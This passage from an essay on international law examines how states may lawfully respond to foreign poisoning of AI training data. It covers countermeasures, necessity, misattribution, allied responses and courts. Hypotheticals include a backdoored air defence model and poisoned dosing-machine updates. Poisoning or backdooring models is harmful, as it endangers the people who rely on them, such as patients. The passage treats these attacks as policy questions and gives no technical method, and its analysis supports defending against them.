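**Disabling the server** makes sense only if it is still distributing the bad examples. Suppose the insider downloaded them from a server that the foreign agency also uses to supply universities in the victim's country. The government could first warn the universities and tell local internet companies to block the address, which would probably solve the problem without a foreign operation. If that fails and the server is in the wrongdoer's territory, temporarily making it unreachable could qualify as a countermeasure. Deleting its contents would be harder to defend and would also destroy evidence.

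If the agency rents the server in the Netherlands, the excuse doesn't cover a breach of Dutch sovereignty. It is better to notify the Dutch government, which accepts a duty of due diligence in cyberspace and can use Dutch law to order the hosting company to act.

### Poisoning the wrongdoer's data in return

Secret retaliation in kind is a punishment rather than a countermeasure, because a government can't be pressured into compliance by damage it doesn't know about. This is true even though such retaliation might deter the next attack and seems proportionate because each side suffers the same sort of loss.

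Reversibility is also doubtful. Some poison survives later training on clean data, so an operator can't promise that a particular model will recover. With an accurate list of the changes, the wrongdoer could repair the dataset but might still have to retrain the model at great cost.

The victim also cannot calculate proportionality reliably. It might aim for a $200 million setback and cause a $2 billion one if the other state uses the same data for its hospitals. If patients died, the response could violate the ban on force and could never be a lawful countermeasure. A third country that had downloaded the dataset would have its own complaint, and the victim could not use the original insider's crime as a defence if the poisoning breached an obligation to that country.

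A lawyer might defend one version of this response. The victim alters a closed dataset before anyone trains on it, keeps a complete record of the changes and immediately tells the wrongdoer that the data are no longer reliable. It offers the record in exchange for the list from Case D. The other state then has a reason to comply, and can restore the data if it does. This is more like locking a file and holding the key than covert poisoning. But the victim still has to be sure that nobody else uses the data and that the other state receives the warning before the next training run. It would also find it hard to explain why it chose this when it could suspend a treaty instead.

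### A state that recognises no breach

The choice of rule determines which of these responses need a legal justification and whether the injured state has one. In Case A, if the contractor's state follows the African Union's approach, it could demand reparation and take countermeasures before anyone had trained a model on the images. Under the effects-based approach, it might have to wait until the classifier failed.

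The UK does not recognise sovereignty as a separate rule of international law. If the altered labels are too minor to be coercive, the UK therefore has no unlawful act to answer with a countermeasure and, as Kurosaki points out, can only use retorsion or plead necessity.

This gap affects some states more than others. A government that doesn't regard a minor intrusion as unlawful can, on its own view, respond with a minor intrusion without needing a legal excuse. Britain's GCHQ, for example, could enter the poisoner's network to look for the list of altered labels. But Britain could not lawfully suspend an air services agreement, because that would breach a treaty whatever view it takes of sovereignty. Its position therefore suits a state with a capable cyber agency better than one whose best means of pressure are treaties and money.

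A court would not apply different customary law to each state merely because they had published different views. If it found that sovereignty was a rule, GCHQ's intrusion would need an excuse. The UK, as the injured state, could then cite the break-in at the contractor as the prior breach, but it would still have to show that it had met the other conditions, including calling on the other state to comply with its obligations.

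### When the victim blames the wrong state

The International Law Commission says that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril", so an honest mistake is no defence. If analysts are 70% confident that a certain government ran the insider, and their estimate is sound, there is a 30% chance that suspending a treaty will wrong an innocent state. That state could then demand reparation and, if it doesn't get any, take countermeasures of its own.

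Blaming the wrong state does less harm when the response breaks no legal obligation. Expelling an innocent diplomat damages relations but is within the host state's rights. Filtering carries almost no legal risk, because a developer may drop suspect data without knowing who altered them. It therefore makes sense to start with protective measures and retorsion, and to keep countermeasures for cases where the evidence of state involvement is strong. Choosing reversible countermeasures also limits the compensation the injured state would owe if new evidence cleared the accused state.

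### Can allies take countermeasures too?

Brazil and Kenya, where the Canadian company's dosing model injured patients, may each take countermeasures on their own behalf. The dispute is over whether a country that suffered no injury, such as Argentina, could suspend a treaty with the state that poisoned the data because Brazil asked it to.

Article 54 preserves the right of certain states other than the injured state to take "lawful measures" to end the breach and obtain reparation for the victim, but leaves open whether these include countermeasures. In 2001 the International Law Commission called countermeasures by such states controversial and the practice embryonic.

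Governments have since disagreed about whether states that are not directly injured may take countermeasures in support of a victim. Estonia's president argued in 2019 that they may, while France rejected such measures the same year. A small country may have little that a large wrongdoer wants and no agency able to disable a server, so the right to respond alone may be of very little use to it. But ten allies could each impose a modest measure and together do far more damage than the original wrong. They might also all rely on the same mistaken intelligence.

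The case for allied countermeasures is strongest when the poisoner has broken an obligation owed to everyone, such as the ban on aggression. It is weak when the poisoner has only altered labels at one contractor. In most poisoning cases, a cautious ally would stick to measures that break none of its own obligations, such as sharing technical evidence, lending engineers, filtering the same data or imposing its own sanctions.

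Allies already coordinate such sanctions. In July 2026 the EU and the UK adopted cyber sanctions simultaneously for the first time (Willkie, 2026). British officials had linked Russia's FSB Centre 16 to a failed attack on Poland's energy grid that they said could have left 500,000 people without electricity in winter. Kurosaki cautions that parallel sanctions, each imposed under domestic law, don't amount to a joint finding that anyone violated international law, which he considers necessary for any collective response beyond retorsion.

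### Why necessity rarely fits a dormant backdoor

A victim that can't identify the poisoner may plead necessity under Article 25. Unlike a countermeasure, this plea doesn't require a prior breach or a culprit. In 1967 the British government bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground outside British waters, to burn the oil that threatened the coast. Britain gave no legal justification but stressed that other efforts had failed, and no state protested. The International Law Commission uses the incident to illustrate the plea.

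A state may plead necessity only if its act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously impair an essential interest of another state. It may not rely on the plea if it contributed to the danger, so a state whose ministry ignored repeated warnings about its data supplier would have a weaker case.

Suppose engineers discover the backdoor in the air defence model. The danger is grave, but they don't know when an aircraft with the trigger signature will arrive, or whether one ever will. The Commission requires the peril to be established objectively, "not merely apprehended as possible". Kurosaki also thinks hidden corruption fits this test poorly.

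In the Danube case, the court accepted that a distant peril may count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. A backdoor programmed to activate on a fixed date two years ahead might meet this requirement. But the owner would also have two years to retrain the model, install another system or put people back in charge. The plea of necessity fails if any of these lawful alternatives would work, even if it is more expensive or less convenient than entering a foreign network.

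Necessity fits an active emergency better. For example, a foreign server might be sending poisoned updates to dosing machines every hour, while the hospitals can't disconnect the machines without endangering patients and the server's host government can't be reached. Blocking the server for a few hours might then be the only way to protect the patients. Even then, the victim state must do no more than necessary, and it may owe compensation for material losses.

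### Consultation and courts

A government that suspects poisoning may achieve more by asking the other state about it before responding. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. If a model starts to fail dangerously, either side could use the channel to warn the other, ask whether an operation is under way or request the list of altered data. The suspected state could also use it to deny involvement before the other retaliates.

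Before taking a countermeasure, the injured state must call on the other state to comply with its obligations. It can do this by sending a question through a channel between the two states, if it sets out what happened and what it wants. The other state may still falsely deny responsibility, and the injured state may reveal a weakness by admitting that its air defence model has failed.

A court could settle the disputed points with more authority, but only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The UK is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a standing declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Other disputes can reach the court by special agreement or under a treaty that gives it jurisdiction, as the American friendship treaty with Nicaragua did. No general treaty of that kind covers poisoned training data, so a victim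 state would have to look for another such treaty that the operation also breached.

Once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions, the victim must suspend its countermeasures, provided the other side takes part in good faith. This suits cases like Case D, where the act is over and the dispute is about reparation. The court could order compensation and possibly disclosure, but it could not enforce either order itself. After Nicaragua won in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government dropped the case before the court had fixed the compensation.
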